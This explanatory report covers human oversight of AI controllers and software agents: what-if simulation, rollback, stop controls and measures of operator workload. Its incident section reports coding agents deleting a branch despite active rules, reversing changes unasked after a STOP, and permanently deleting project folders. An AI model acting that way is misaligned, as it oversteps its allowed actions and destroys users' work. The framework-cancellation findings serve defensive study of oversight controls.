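A simulator usually takes its chance events from a pseudorandom number generator, which produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. Using the same seed in both branches often fails to give them the same wind and faults, and Buffalo and colleagues use a simulated epidemic to show why. Without a vaccine, person 1 catches the disease. The program uses the first random number for that infection, the second for person 1's incubation time and the third to decide whether person 2 falls ill. With the vaccine, person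 1 stays healthy and needs no incubation time, so the program uses the second number for person 2 instead of the third. Person 2's outcome can differ for that reason alone.

The same thing can happen on a grid. If the override prevents a line from tripping, the simulator no longer draws a repair time, so it draws every later demand figure from one place earlier in the random sequence. The operator then compares two evenings with different demand, believing that only the override differs.

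Buffalo and colleagues propose computing each random number from the seed and a name for the event, so that "demand at substation North at 16:25" gets the same number in every branch. Developers still have to decide what counts as the same event. Suppose a train breaks down on platform 3, and the override would have sent a different train there. Developers must decide whether the breakdown belongs to the train or to the platform, and their choice may determine which branch looks better.

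The operator can test whether the two branches are aligned by replacing an action with an identical one. If the simulator and controller are otherwise deterministic, any difference between the branches means they are misaligned. A match is less conclusive, because a real override may change the order of events even if the identical action did not. The interface should offer this test as a single command. It should also plot the demand and faults of both branches under the results and mark any event that occurs in only one of them, such as the repair of a line that never tripped in the other.

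### Running enough rollouts

A single rollout shows only one of the many ways events could unfold after a decision made now, whereas a review of past events can use the demand that was recorded. Suppose demand varies randomly across the region. On average, the switching still peaks five points higher than the 30 MW change, but the gap varies because extra demand on one side of the line affects the two actions differently. To measure this variation, the operator simulates both actions with the same demand, records the difference, and repeats this with new demand. The standard deviation of these paired differences is 8 points.

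If the differences follow a bell curve, the switching will have the lower peak in about 27 per cent of pairs, so an operator who runs only one pair has that chance of seeing the wrong action look better.

More pairs help. The 95% interval for the mean difference is

5 ± t × 8/√n

where n is the number of pairs and t is a factor that allows for having estimated the spread from few runs. Five pairs give t = 2.78 and an interval of 5 ± 9.9, or −4.9 to 14.9, so the operator can't tell which action has the lower average peak. With twenty pairs, t = 2.09 and the interval is 5 ± 3.7, or 1.3 to 8.7. The 30 MW change is now fairly clearly ahead on average, at a cost of 480 simulator steps for an hour's rollout of each branch.

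Sharing the demand between the branches usually narrows the interval. Buffalo and colleagues give the standard formula, which for peaks A and B is

Var(mean difference) = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when A and B tend to be high on the same evenings. A heavy evening raises both peaks, and the subtraction removes what they have in common. With separate random demand for each action the covariance is zero. If each peak has a standard deviation of 10 points, the intervals compare as follows:

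| Rollouts of each action | Same demand in both | Separate demand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 ± 9.9 | 5 ± 14.6 |
| 20 | 5 ± 3.7 | 5 ± 6.4 |

With separate demand, the operator would need about 56 rollouts of each action to match the precision of twenty pairs. But if high demand raised one peak and lowered the other, the covariance would be negative and pairing would widen the interval. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) notes that theory guarantees an improvement only for some kinds of model.

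The operator also needs to know how often the line would overload, which the mean peak doesn't show. If peaks follow a bell curve with the same spread of 10 points after either action, the line would overload on about 38 per cent of evenings after the switching (average peak 97) and 21 per cent after the 30 MW change (average peak 92). These shares are easier to act on than a five-point difference in means, and they show that neither action is safe. The interface should display them with the number of rollouts and the interval.

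Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, similarly requires that an alternative used to explain a learned policy lead to the desired result with reasonable certainty, despite chance events. In a user study, explanations from a method built on this and other requirements helped people understand an agent better than explanations from an older method. The study does not isolate the effect of certainty, and the method struggled when there were many possible actions, as there are on a grid.

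### A simulator that departs from the real system

Extra rollouts reduce the error from random demand, but they repeat any mistake in the simulator, so an interval of ±3.7 points can be centred on the wrong number.

Grid2Op includes a simplified tool for what-if questions, called *Simulator*, which its documentation compares to the tools operators have in control rooms. *Simulator* ignores the waiting time before a switch can be used again, does not drain batteries, and keeps overloaded lines connected. In the full environment, according to the documentation, a line is disconnected by default after two time steps above its limit.

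This could decide the comparison on the overloaded line. With the simplified tool, the operator would see an overload that ends at 16:20, once the power station has responded. With five-minute steps and the default rule, the line would disconnect at around 16:10 and its power would shift to neighbouring lines. The two-step limit is a setting, and the protection on a real line may allow more or less time, so the operator needs to know which rule the simulator used.

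An operator can notice a poor simulator by comparing its past predictions with later measurements. The interface should record these comparisons and summarize them next to each new result, for instance as the typical error in line load predicted an hour ahead. It should also list the mechanisms the simulator omits that are relevant to the chosen action. For example, it should warn that simulated batteries do not run down, but only when the alternative uses a battery.

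Stress tests are another safeguard. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* describes raising demand and generation together in small steps, up to 10 per cent, until an action no longer keeps every line within its limit. The tester can also disconnect lines one at a time and count how many of these losses the action can withstand. If the 30 MW change works up to an increase of 8 per cent and the switching only up to 3 per cent, the operator can prefer the change without trusting the exact forecast. But a stress test relies on the same model of the grid, so repeating the comparison on a second simulator can be worthwhile. *grid2op scenario* describes how AI4REALNET's scenario files allow for this in development, with noisy observations and a choice of calculation programs.

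### A horizon too short to show the harm

Even a simulation depth that seems long can be too short if the action only postpones the problem. A battery holding 30 MWh can supply 30 MW for an hour. If the operator starts using it at that rate at 16:00 and simulates 12 five-minute steps, the branch shows the line as safe throughout but ends just as the battery runs out, perhaps an hour before the evening peak.

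The operator should look at how the branch ends. A load that is still climbing, a nearly empty battery or a switch that can't be used for another half hour means that the simulation stopped before all the consequences appeared. The interface could show these alongside the highest load and suggest simulating as far as the next known event, such as the evening peak or the end of a repair. It could also report how long the grid stays within its limits if nobody takes further action, a measure that Grid2Op's guide suggests for choosing between actions. Unlike the highest load in the first hour, this measure would reveal an overload that an action had only postponed to the 61st minute.

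A longer rollout is not always better, or even possible, because forecasts get worse with time and Grid2Op's built-in forecasts cover a fixed number of steps. The operator may have to supply forecasts for later steps. Grid2Op's documentation warns that poor forecasts produce useless answers. This is less of a problem in a review, because the recorded demand covers the whole evening.

### A policy on unfamiliar ground

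In the simulation, the AI controller resumes control after the override. A learned policy trains mostly on situations that its own decisions produce. An override can put the grid into a configuration that the policy rarely encountered in training, and the policy may then act badly. The operator would see a poor outcome and blame the override rather than the controller's later actions.

Such a branch misleads only an operator who would keep control. If the operator would hand control back, the controller's clumsy behaviour is part of what would happen, so the branch is a fair warning.

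Reusing the controller's recorded actions after the override does not solve the problem. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested how quickly a record goes out of date, using language-model agents that repair software. The experiment restored a run at an early or late point, handed it to a different model, and compared what followed with the original record. The next action differed after 74 to 77 per cent of the early handovers, and only 3 to 8 per cent of the remaining recorded states still applied. Gonuguntla changed the model instead of a single action, so these figures don't predict the effect of an override, but they show how little of a record may still apply after a change.

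The experiment also included control runs, in which the same model continued from the restored point. The smaller model diverged from its own record in more than 90 per cent of these runs, and the larger in about half, even though both ran at "temperature 0", a setting that is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choices. When an operator sees the two branches separate after an override, the separation could therefore be due to randomness rather than the override.

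*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with this by running each continuation several times and reporting how often the agent repeats its recorded actions. Sharing random events between branches works well for demand, but it is hard here because the language model soon receives different text in each branch. Shah's method also helps choose which decision to question. If the agent repeats an early step, it also makes every later decision again, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new decision still clearly changes the result.

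Language-model agents bring two further complications. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that recorded tool responses are not enough if the agent makes different tool calls when rerun. *Planarian* requires that the agent's context match the restored environment. Otherwise, an agent that remembers opening breaker N3 will plan as if it were open, even though the override has left it closed.

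The operator can spot such trouble in the controller's later actions, for instance when it repeatedly opens and closes the same breaker. The interface should list the controller's actions in both branches side by side and flag states unlike those the controller was trained on. It should also offer a control branch with the original action, and one in which nobody acts after the override. If the 30 MW change looks better whether or not the controller acts afterwards, the operator has less reason to worry about the policy.

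### Testing overseers by replay

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) is a benchmark that uses replay to score overseers. It tests whether an overseer can find the decisive mistake in an agent's work and correct it with one action. All the overseers are AI models. The agents they oversee do back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and correcting stock.

The benchmark restores the shop to its state just before the step the overseer picked, having checked that every recorded observation comes back exactly. It then carries out the overseer's replacement action and lets the same agent continue, and does this five times. It also runs five continuations with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The placebo is needed because agents can succeed without any correction. When Canale and Soulis replayed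 the original action from randomly chosen steps, the agents went on to succeed 27.7 per cent of the time.

In the first test, 13 models each studied 62 failed runs and were told that the runs had failed. The agents had failed these tasks repeatedly, and Canale and Soulis excluded runs that often succeeded when restarted. Grok 4.7 scored highest, raising the success rate by 51.3 points, with a 95% interval of about 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3 points, though it gained 15 points when allowed to reason for longer. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. Every model failed to repair the same five runs.

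One run shows how a plausible override can do harm. The agent had failed only because its e-mail to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the e-mail, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations for each model. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead raised a refund from €2.66 to €12.26, and the agent failed all five times. In the placebo continuations, which kept the original refund, it succeeded in three of five. Without that comparison, the override would have looked useless rather than harmful.

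In the second test, five models supervised 87 runs step by step, without knowing which 62 were heading for failure and which 25 for success. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, the model could let the action proceed or replace it, but it could intervene only once per run. Each intervention carried a five-point penalty. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first with a net gain of 29.1 points per run, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, with 27.5. GPT-6.1 Sol came last with 18.1.

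The supervisors' results differed because of what they did and when, not because some failed to notice trouble. Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and in between one and eight of the 25 sound ones. On the failing runs, GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it diagnosed them afterwards but only 30.6 when it supervised them live. As a live supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The three other models that took both tests showed no clear gap between them.

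The results come from one simulated shop, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The shop is deterministic, so the agent is the only source of randomness, whereas a grid also has weather and demand. Canale and Soulis used replay to score the supervisors' decisions, but the supervisors could not simulate an alternative before choosing it, so the results don't show whether a what-if service would have helped. They also aren't direct evidence about human operators. A service like A3S could easily include the placebo, though, by rerunning the controller's original action alongside every override.

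## Undoing an action in the live system

A state restore sets a simulation back to 16:00, but a breaker that the AI controller opened in the live system at 16:00 stays open until someone closes it. Software agents have the same limitation. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish an agent's context (its instructions and its record of the work so far) from the world it acts on. Software can always restore the context to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some of the changes to the world. If the operator rewinds an agent to the moment before it sent an e-mail, the agent loses its record of sending it, but the recipient still has the e-mail.

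Even a successful live rollback does not take the system back in time. Zhai and colleagues call an action a reversible if another action a⁻¹ cancels it:

a⁻¹(a(W)) = W

where W is the state of the world. The equation assumes that nothing else changes in between. By 16:30 demand has moved and other operators have switched other lines, so closing the breaker can't bring back the grid of 16:00, and nobody would want it to. The operator wants the grid to be as it would have been at 16:30 if the breaker had never opened.

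In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file after someone else had also edited the file. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the other person's changes in all eight tests. A merge, which removes only the agent's changes, kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

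### Reversible, compensable and permanent actions

Waghmare and Sufi say an action can be reversed exactly only if the earlier state was recorded in full, the agent or operator can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An action is compensable if a further step leads to an acceptable result with a known, limited loss. In the table, the software examples come from their paper and from Zhai and colleagues, and the grid examples are illustrations.

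| Kind of action | Power grid | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly reversible | Opening a breaker, if the operator closes it again before any line overloads | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | Moving 30 MW between power stations; the operator can move it back but still pays for the time it ran | Booking a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Permanent | Cutting off a district for 20 minutes; reconnecting it does not give those 20 minutes back | Deleting the only copy of some data |

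Zhai and colleagues count a sent e-mail as compensable because the agent can send a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi count it as permanent because the recipient may already have read it. A correction is enough if the e-mail gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it contained a customer's medical record.

The name of a command is often not enough to determine whether it can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it. The versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested restored all the text in a plain text box, but Safari restored none. All three lost drafts in a rich-text editor. Similarly, opening a breaker is no longer exactly reversible once it has caused a neighbouring line to trip.

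### A live rollback, step by step

Suppose an agent is paying 20 invoices, and the operator notices that it has used an outdated exchange rate since invoice 4. Payments for invoices 4 to 6 have gone out at the wrong rate, and the agent has just sent the payment for invoice 7 to the bank. The operator has to stop the run, find out which payments went through, restore a checkpoint (a saved state of the agent's work), correct the payments with the bank and the suppliers, and let the agent continue.

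Commands to stop or pause an agent can fail. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building software agents, using small programs that involve no language model. In every framework, Khan found a set-up in which an action took effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled, usually because the action was running in a separate, parallel thread that the cancellation did not reach. Five of the frameworks can hold an action until a person approves it, and in all five, another action planned for the same step went ahead during the pause. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, LangGraph, this happened to all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request and to none of the 331 in later steps that did not depend on it. These tests show that the failures are possible but do not measure how often they occur. When language models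 worked through more realistic customer-service tasks, they made their changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear.

A stop button may also only send a request. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several frameworks and protocols, including MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Under MCP, a tool that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets a stricter rule. Once the software accepts a stop, no new tool or model request may start, open approval requests must lapse, and any helper agents must stop.

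Next, the operator must find out which actions finished. Invoice 7 is the difficult one because the bank may have paid it even though no confirmation arrived. For such cases, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* proposes telling the agent separately which actions "did not run" and which "did not finish". Logs can also be out of date. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a project whose log still read "in execution" although nothing was running. The operator should therefore check invoice 7 with the bank, not the agent.

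The choice of checkpoint determines how much finished work survives. In *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (2026), Zhai and colleagues recommend going back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the corrected instructions, which here means just before invoice 4. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this rule produced results of similar quality to starting over and discarded about a fifteenth as many finished steps as starting over did.

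A checkpoint can also be incomplete. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) in Git, a program that tracks versions of files. When the commit completed a merge, the undo restored the files but not the record that a merge was in progress.

Restoring the checkpoint does not reverse the three wrong payments. The usual way to undo actions in outside systems is the saga pattern, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to a 1987 paper on databases. Each step has a compensating step, and the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. For a wrong payment, the compensating step might be a top-up or a request for a refund.

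Compensation can undo other people's work if they have changed the system since the agent acted. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a colleague added a commit after the agent's. The command for undoing the latest commit then removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started. A simple safeguard is to check whether anything has changed since the agent's action and, if so, hand the case to a person.

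Finally, the agent may repeat work when it resumes. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of an agent that transfers $500, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. Banks can recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the restored agent creates a new number, so the bank pays again. In their experiment with a simulated bank and other services, the agent duplicated the action in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. They propose keeping a log outside the agent and comparing each new request with it by amount and recipient. They had not yet built this, and it would have trouble telling a deliberate second $500 payment from a duplicate.

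*Resume Means Resume* (2026), a second paper by Khan, covers five frameworks and reports related faults. CrewAI's developers promise in their documentation that a restored run will not repeat completed work, but it did. LangGraph repeated nothing after a pause for approval, but after a crash it reran a task whose result it had already saved. When several processes resumed the same approved run at once, nearly all of them carried out the action, so a single approval could lead to several payments.

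Researchers have paid less attention to recovery than to what agents can do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, add that developers often test recovery only in environments they can reset, which avoids the hardest part of the problem.

### What people reported when control failed

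Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, studied incidents with AI coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Yan searched GitHub, where users publicly report software problems, and found 1,161 candidate reports about Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI. A script ranked them by signs of a consequential action, a stated expectation of control, and an attempt to intervene or recover. Yan screened the 90 highest-ranked new reports and 16 from an earlier search, and included 28, which described 30 episodes.

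In 17 episodes a control existed and worked as designed, but the user could not see what it covered. One user kept safety rules in a project subfolder, but the agent loaded them only when it opened files with one particular tool, and it was editing through other commands. It corrupted a file, and the backup copied the damage, so restoring the backup didn't fix the file. In five episodes people relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it, and in five more they did not know the agent could do what it did. Only three involved the failure of a control that the user had understood correctly. In one of these, Gemini CLI listed 14 active rules against dangerous commands, and the agent still deleted a branch (a separate line of development) twice.

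Sixteen people noticed the problem only after damage had occurred, and nine noticed it during the action. Their interventions contained the problem fully in six episodes, partly in eight and not at all in eight. In the rest, people did not try or the outcome is unknown. One user typed "STOP" when the agent began edits nobody had asked for. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to reverse its changes without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work. Another user kept pressing Continue after a safety block, and according to the logs, the run ended the same way 15 times.

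Yan rated the work of recovery as low in one episode, moderate in eleven, high in five and extreme in two, but did not measure it in hours or money. The other eleven reports did not describe it. Part of the difficulty was working out which record was correct. When some Codex users resumed an interrupted task, the display jumped back to an older point even though the later work was still on disk, so they risked repeating that work. The developers fixed this for new cases, but users whose history was already stuck had to edit the saved files by hand.

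These numbers come from only 30 episodes and cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are. Filing a public report is voluntary, and people have more reason to do it when something has gone badly wrong. Yan then read the best-documented reports first and left 510 promising ones unread. No report describes anyone noticing the problem before the action began, but this is weak evidence that people rarely do, because someone who catches a bad command in time usually has no incident to report. Yan also coded every episode alone and skipped a planned consistency check. The study is much better evidence of how control can fail, particularly in cases that other users reproduced or that Yan confirmed in the source code.

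### Showing what a stop or a recovery did

Yan recommends that a stop leave a visible, lasting change of state and separate completed actions from cancelled ones. For the invoice agent, the screen could show:

```
STOPPED 16:02   No payment will start until you resume.
Paid:           invoices 1–6
Unknown:        invoice 7 (no reply from the bank)
Not started:    invoices 8–20
```

The message has to stay on screen so that a colleague who takes over at 17:00 can see that the run is stopped and that invoice 7 needs checking. The message must also be true, so the software has to block new payments as well as display it.

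After a recovery, the interface should make clear which state has been restored. Yan suggests separating the conversation, the files and outside systems, and showing what the agent will repeat before offering a Continue button. If an operator returns to the checkpoint before invoice 4, the screen should warn that the agent's record is back at invoice 3 but the bank has already paid invoices 4 to 6. An operator who saw only "restored successfully" might press Continue and pay them twice. Yan offers these as requirements to test, and they take little enough work to be worth trying.

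### Going back to an approval point

Rollback is much simpler when the work has not yet affected anything outside the program. *MechFoundry* (Luo, Conte and colleagues, 2026) presents software that calculates how everyday objects bend under load. The software waits for the user's approval at six points, including the object's size, where it is held and loaded, and its material. It saves a checkpoint at every stage, and the user can return to any earlier approval point and decide again, which discards all later steps. An engineer who finds that a bench is held at the wrong feet can go back and correct this, but then has to approve the material again. Redoing the discarded steps takes little time because they are only calculations. A complete analysis took 6.5 minutes on average in 50 trials, which an AI agent ran in place of a person.

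Returning to an earlier checkpoint helps only if the software uses the operator's new decision. Khan approved an action in LangGraph, then returned to the same checkpoint and rejected the action. LangGraph saved the rejection but applied the earlier approval again.

### Checking permanent actions beforehand

An undo button can't reverse a permanent action, so any check has to happen before the agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting an agent take exactly reversible actions and report them afterwards. It should ask before taking compensable actions or stay within an approved budget for them, and it should never take a permanent action without explicit authorisation. If reversal depends on a saved copy, the software must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts, and otherwise treat the action as permanent.

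This policy needs reliable labels. Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft labels for 536 software tools and classed 115 as permanent. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more severe than the draft. Developers should therefore treat an action as permanent when in doubt, although this leads to more approval requests, and too many can make operators less careful.

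Giving the agent fewer permanent actions is a better way to limit the requests. Zhai and colleagues recommend adding ways to cancel an action and leaving permanent steps until late in the work. The invoice agent could prepare all 20 payments and release them together after one check, so the exchange rate could have been corrected before any money was sent. An agent can often move files to a trash folder instead of deleting them permanently. In one of Yan's episodes, an agent had used the trash earlier in the session, but after failing to move some folders, it deleted them permanently, and the user lost five project directories.

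On a power grid, waiting for approval can itself do permanent harm. If an operator has to cut off one district to prevent a wider blackout, a few minutes of checking may let the blackout spread to the whole region. Operators therefore have to check the action before an emergency, when they have time to simulate the disconnection and agree on the conditions under which they or the AI controller may carry it out.

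## How cognitive load and oversight quality are measured

An operator can find an approval screen easy to use and still approve the wrong action. Researchers comparing interfaces therefore have to measure cognitive load and oversight quality separately.

### Questionnaires, second tasks and body signals

The best-known questionnaire is the Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and their own performance (where 0 means perfect). In the full version, the operator also picks which scale in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to the load. Each scale's weight is the number of times the operator picks it.

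The weights can change the score a lot. Suppose an operator rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, own performance 40, frustration 30 and physical demand 10. The unweighted average is 48. If the operator picked these scales 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times, respectively, the weighted score is 65. Many researchers skip the weighting, so readers need to check which version each study used before comparing scores.

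NASA-TLX gives one score for the whole task, so two frantic minutes in an otherwise quiet hour may not show up in it. The score also depends on what the operator noticed. Someone who missed a fault without realising it will probably rate their own performance as good, which lowers the load score.

Researchers can measure an operator's spare attention during work by adding a second task. The operator might press a button whenever a small light comes on, and slower presses suggest that the main task leaves less attention free. But the second task adds to the operator's load, and some operators will put the main task first while others will neglect it. The result also depends on which second task the researcher picks, since watching for a light competes with reading a screen more than listening for a tone does. Adding a second task could also be dangerous in a live control room.

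Body signals can indicate workload without the operator having to answer questions. In *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications*, an experiment with 14 participants, heart rate rose in the harder condition and heart rate variability (the variation in the time between beats) fell. Participants also reported higher workload and performed worse. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also with dim light and excitement, so a darker screen can have the same effect on pupil size as harder work. Heart signals have the same weakness because stress, heat and walking also affect them.

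A model that works well for one person may work badly for another. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) presents a model that estimates effort and stress from heartbeat and skin signals. On people whose data was not used in training, its balanced accuracy was 72.2 per cent for effort and 70.0 per cent for stress. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for each of the two classes, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent.

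### Probing situation awareness

Researchers usually test situation awareness by asking questions with known answers. In the freeze method, which Endsley developed, the simulation stops at an unannounced moment and the screens go blank. The operator might then have to say which lines are above 90 per cent of their limit (perception), which of those would overload if line 12 failed (comprehension), and how heavily the worst one will be loaded in half an hour (projection). The researcher scores the answers against the simulator's record. With a state restore service, the researcher could also run the simulation forward from the frozen moment to score the projections.

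Freezing the task interrupts the operator's work, and blanking the screens makes the questions partly a memory test. An operator who knows exactly where to find a number may do the job well without remembering it. Researchers can instead leave the screens on, ask one question at a time and record how long each answer takes. But the questions add to the operator's load, and a question about line 12 may alert the operator to a problem there. Researchers can also ask operators to rate their own awareness, but the ratings partly reflect confidence, and operators cannot report what they failed to notice.

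### Why low load can go with poor detection

A researcher who measured only cognitive load would conclude that an interface was excellent even if its operator caught no faults. Accepting everything an AI controller does is the easiest way to supervise it, so an operator who did this would give low scores on NASA-TLX, respond quickly to the light in a secondary task and have a calm heartbeat.

Very low load may make detection worse. *A neuroergonomics model to evaluating nuclear power plants operators' performance* (2024) describes the relation between workload and performance as typically U-shaped, with people doing worse at both extremes. Rodrigues, Paiva and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive Impact and Psychophysiological Effects of Stress Using a Biomonitoring Platform*, mention frequent reports that air traffic controllers make many errors when traffic is light.

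A fall in cognitive load is an improvement only if detection does not get worse. If both fall, the operators are probably checking less. If load rises and detection improves, the organisation has to decide whether operators can sustain the extra effort for a whole shift.

### Oversight as signal detection

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), mentions an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its assessments in 95 per cent of cases. Like any rate of agreement, this figure does not show whether the other 5 per cent were the cases Viogén got wrong or a random selection.

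Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty decisions the operator overrides, and the false override rate, F, is the share of sound decisions the operator overrides. The theory assumes that each decision arouses some degree of suspicion in the operator, who overrides it if the suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. Faulty decisions arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound decisions arouse more than some faulty ones.

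The distance between the two groups, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. An operator with a d′ of zero cannot tell faulty decisions from sound ones. A second quantity, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], describes the operator's threshold for overriding. It is positive when the operator is reluctant to override and negative when the operator overrides readily.

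In an invented test, operators review 200 decisions with each of two interfaces, and 20 of the 200 are faulty.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions overridden | 16 of 20 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Sound decisions overridden | 18 of 180 (10%) | 45 of 180 (25%) |
| d′ | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | 1.28 + 0.67 = 1.96 |
| c | 0.22 | −0.30 |

Operators catch more faults with B because they override more decisions, both faulty and sound, but they distinguish between the two slightly less well. If operators using A lowered their threshold until they also caught 18 faults, the theory predicts they would make about 36 false overrides, compared with 45 for B. Training or new instructions might therefore raise the hit rate with A to match B's.

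The d′ difference of 0.17 could easily be due to chance, though. If every decision is treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.2. It is this wide mostly because there were only 20 faulty decisions. The researchers would need about 750 per interface to distinguish a gap this small from zero. The test does show fairly clearly that operators override sound decisions more often with B.

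The calculation also requires knowing which decisions were faulty. Researchers can plant faults in a simulator, but in real work they have to judge each decision afterwards, which is hard when nobody knows how the alternative would have turned out. Overriding a faulty decision only helps if the replacement is better, so researchers should score the replacement as well.

### What each error costs

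A miss is a faulty decision that the operator lets through. A results in 4 misses and 18 false overrides, and B results in 2 and 45. Choosing B avoids two misses but adds 27 false overrides, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 13.5 times as harmful as a false override.

Suppose each false override causes an unnecessary 30 MW change in generation, which costs €3,000 as in the overloaded-line example. Errors then cost the same with A and B if each miss costs €40,500. If a miss costs €10,000 in extra wear and repairs, the errors cost €94,000 with A and €155,000 with B. If a miss costs €100,000, they cost €454,000 with A and €335,000 with B.

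The break-even point also depends on how common faults are. In the test, one decision in ten was faulty. If a real controller makes one faulty decision in a hundred and the operators' two rates stay the same, a miss has to be about 150 times as bad as a false override before B is worthwhile. The rates probably won't stay the same, because people watch differently when faults are rare.

The EDPS recommends telling operators which error matters more. Its examples are a bank, where blocking a legitimate payment annoys the customer, and breast cancer screening, where missing a tumour can be fatal. Researchers should tell test participants the same thing. Otherwise, a difference between two groups may reflect their guesses about what the researchers want.

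### Measuring time to intervene

Suppose that B shows more detail and operators take longer to read it. They make 15 of their 16 correct overrides in time with A, but only 12 of 18 with B. If a late override is no better than a miss, A now has 5 misses and B has 8. Since A also has fewer false overrides, it is better however much weight each type of error gets.

Response time should be measured from when the first sign of the fault is available, even if the operator hasn't noticed it, to when the override takes effect. Average response time is a poor summary because it leaves out faults that nobody catches, so an operator who catches only the obvious faults can look very fast. The share of faults that operators correct before the deadline is more useful, as long as researchers also report how much time was left.

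### AI4REALNET's evaluation protocol

AI4REALNET has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios for its grid, railway and air traffic systems, according to CORDIS. Many indicators concern the AI controllers, such as their reliability and efficiency. Programs called perturbation agents imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and the evaluators measure how well the system recovers. Other indicators cover trust, usability, how people and the AI learn from each other, and long-term effects on operators. The project plans to produce the results in two validation campaigns, according to its *Evaluation and test protocols*.

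The recovery tests are a good addition, because an operator's hardest cases often come when equipment fails and the controller faces unfamiliar conditions. But having so many indicators makes it easy to find a favourable one. If researchers compared two identical interfaces on 62 independent measures at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would expect about three to show a difference by chance. Researchers comparing interfaces would be wise to name their main measure in advance, preferably the share of faulty decisions that operators correct in time, and to report the false override rate with it.

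### Estimating stress and performance from the heart

AI4REALNET is also developing a Human Assessment Module, which estimates an operator's stress and cognitive performance from an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). According to the project's page on the module, it is meant to adjust how much the AI controller does on its own, "without interacting with the operator". AI4REALNET believes this would increase trust and acceptance.

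AI4REALNET's Human Assessment Module has a separate model for each person, which is trained to link features of their heartbeat to their stress and task results. The guide to the code, *Human Assessment Module*, describes how to collect the training data. The person rests for ten minutes, does a reaction task with letters on a screen, takes a standard stress test of public speaking and mental arithmetic in front of a panel, and repeats the letter task. In use, the program reads new heart features every 60 seconds and prints its estimates.

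The guide defines cognitive performance as

accuracy / (average reaction time × standard deviation of reaction times)

This formula can give operators a higher score for answering faster, even when they make more errors. Suppose an operator answers 95 per cent of the questions correctly in an average of 0.50 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The score is 95 / (0.50 × 0.10) = 1,900. After the stress test, the operator gets 90 per cent right in 0.45 seconds with the same standard deviation, and the score rises to 2,000 although the error rate has doubled.

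Rodrigues, Paiva and colleagues found something similar in the experiment that the protocol follows, which tested 11 Portuguese air traffic controllers. After the stress test, the controllers responded faster on the letter task but made more mistakes. Their heart signals were already returning to normal, so a monitor that relied on those signals could have classified them as recovered. No comparison group repeated the letter task without the stress test, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the change.

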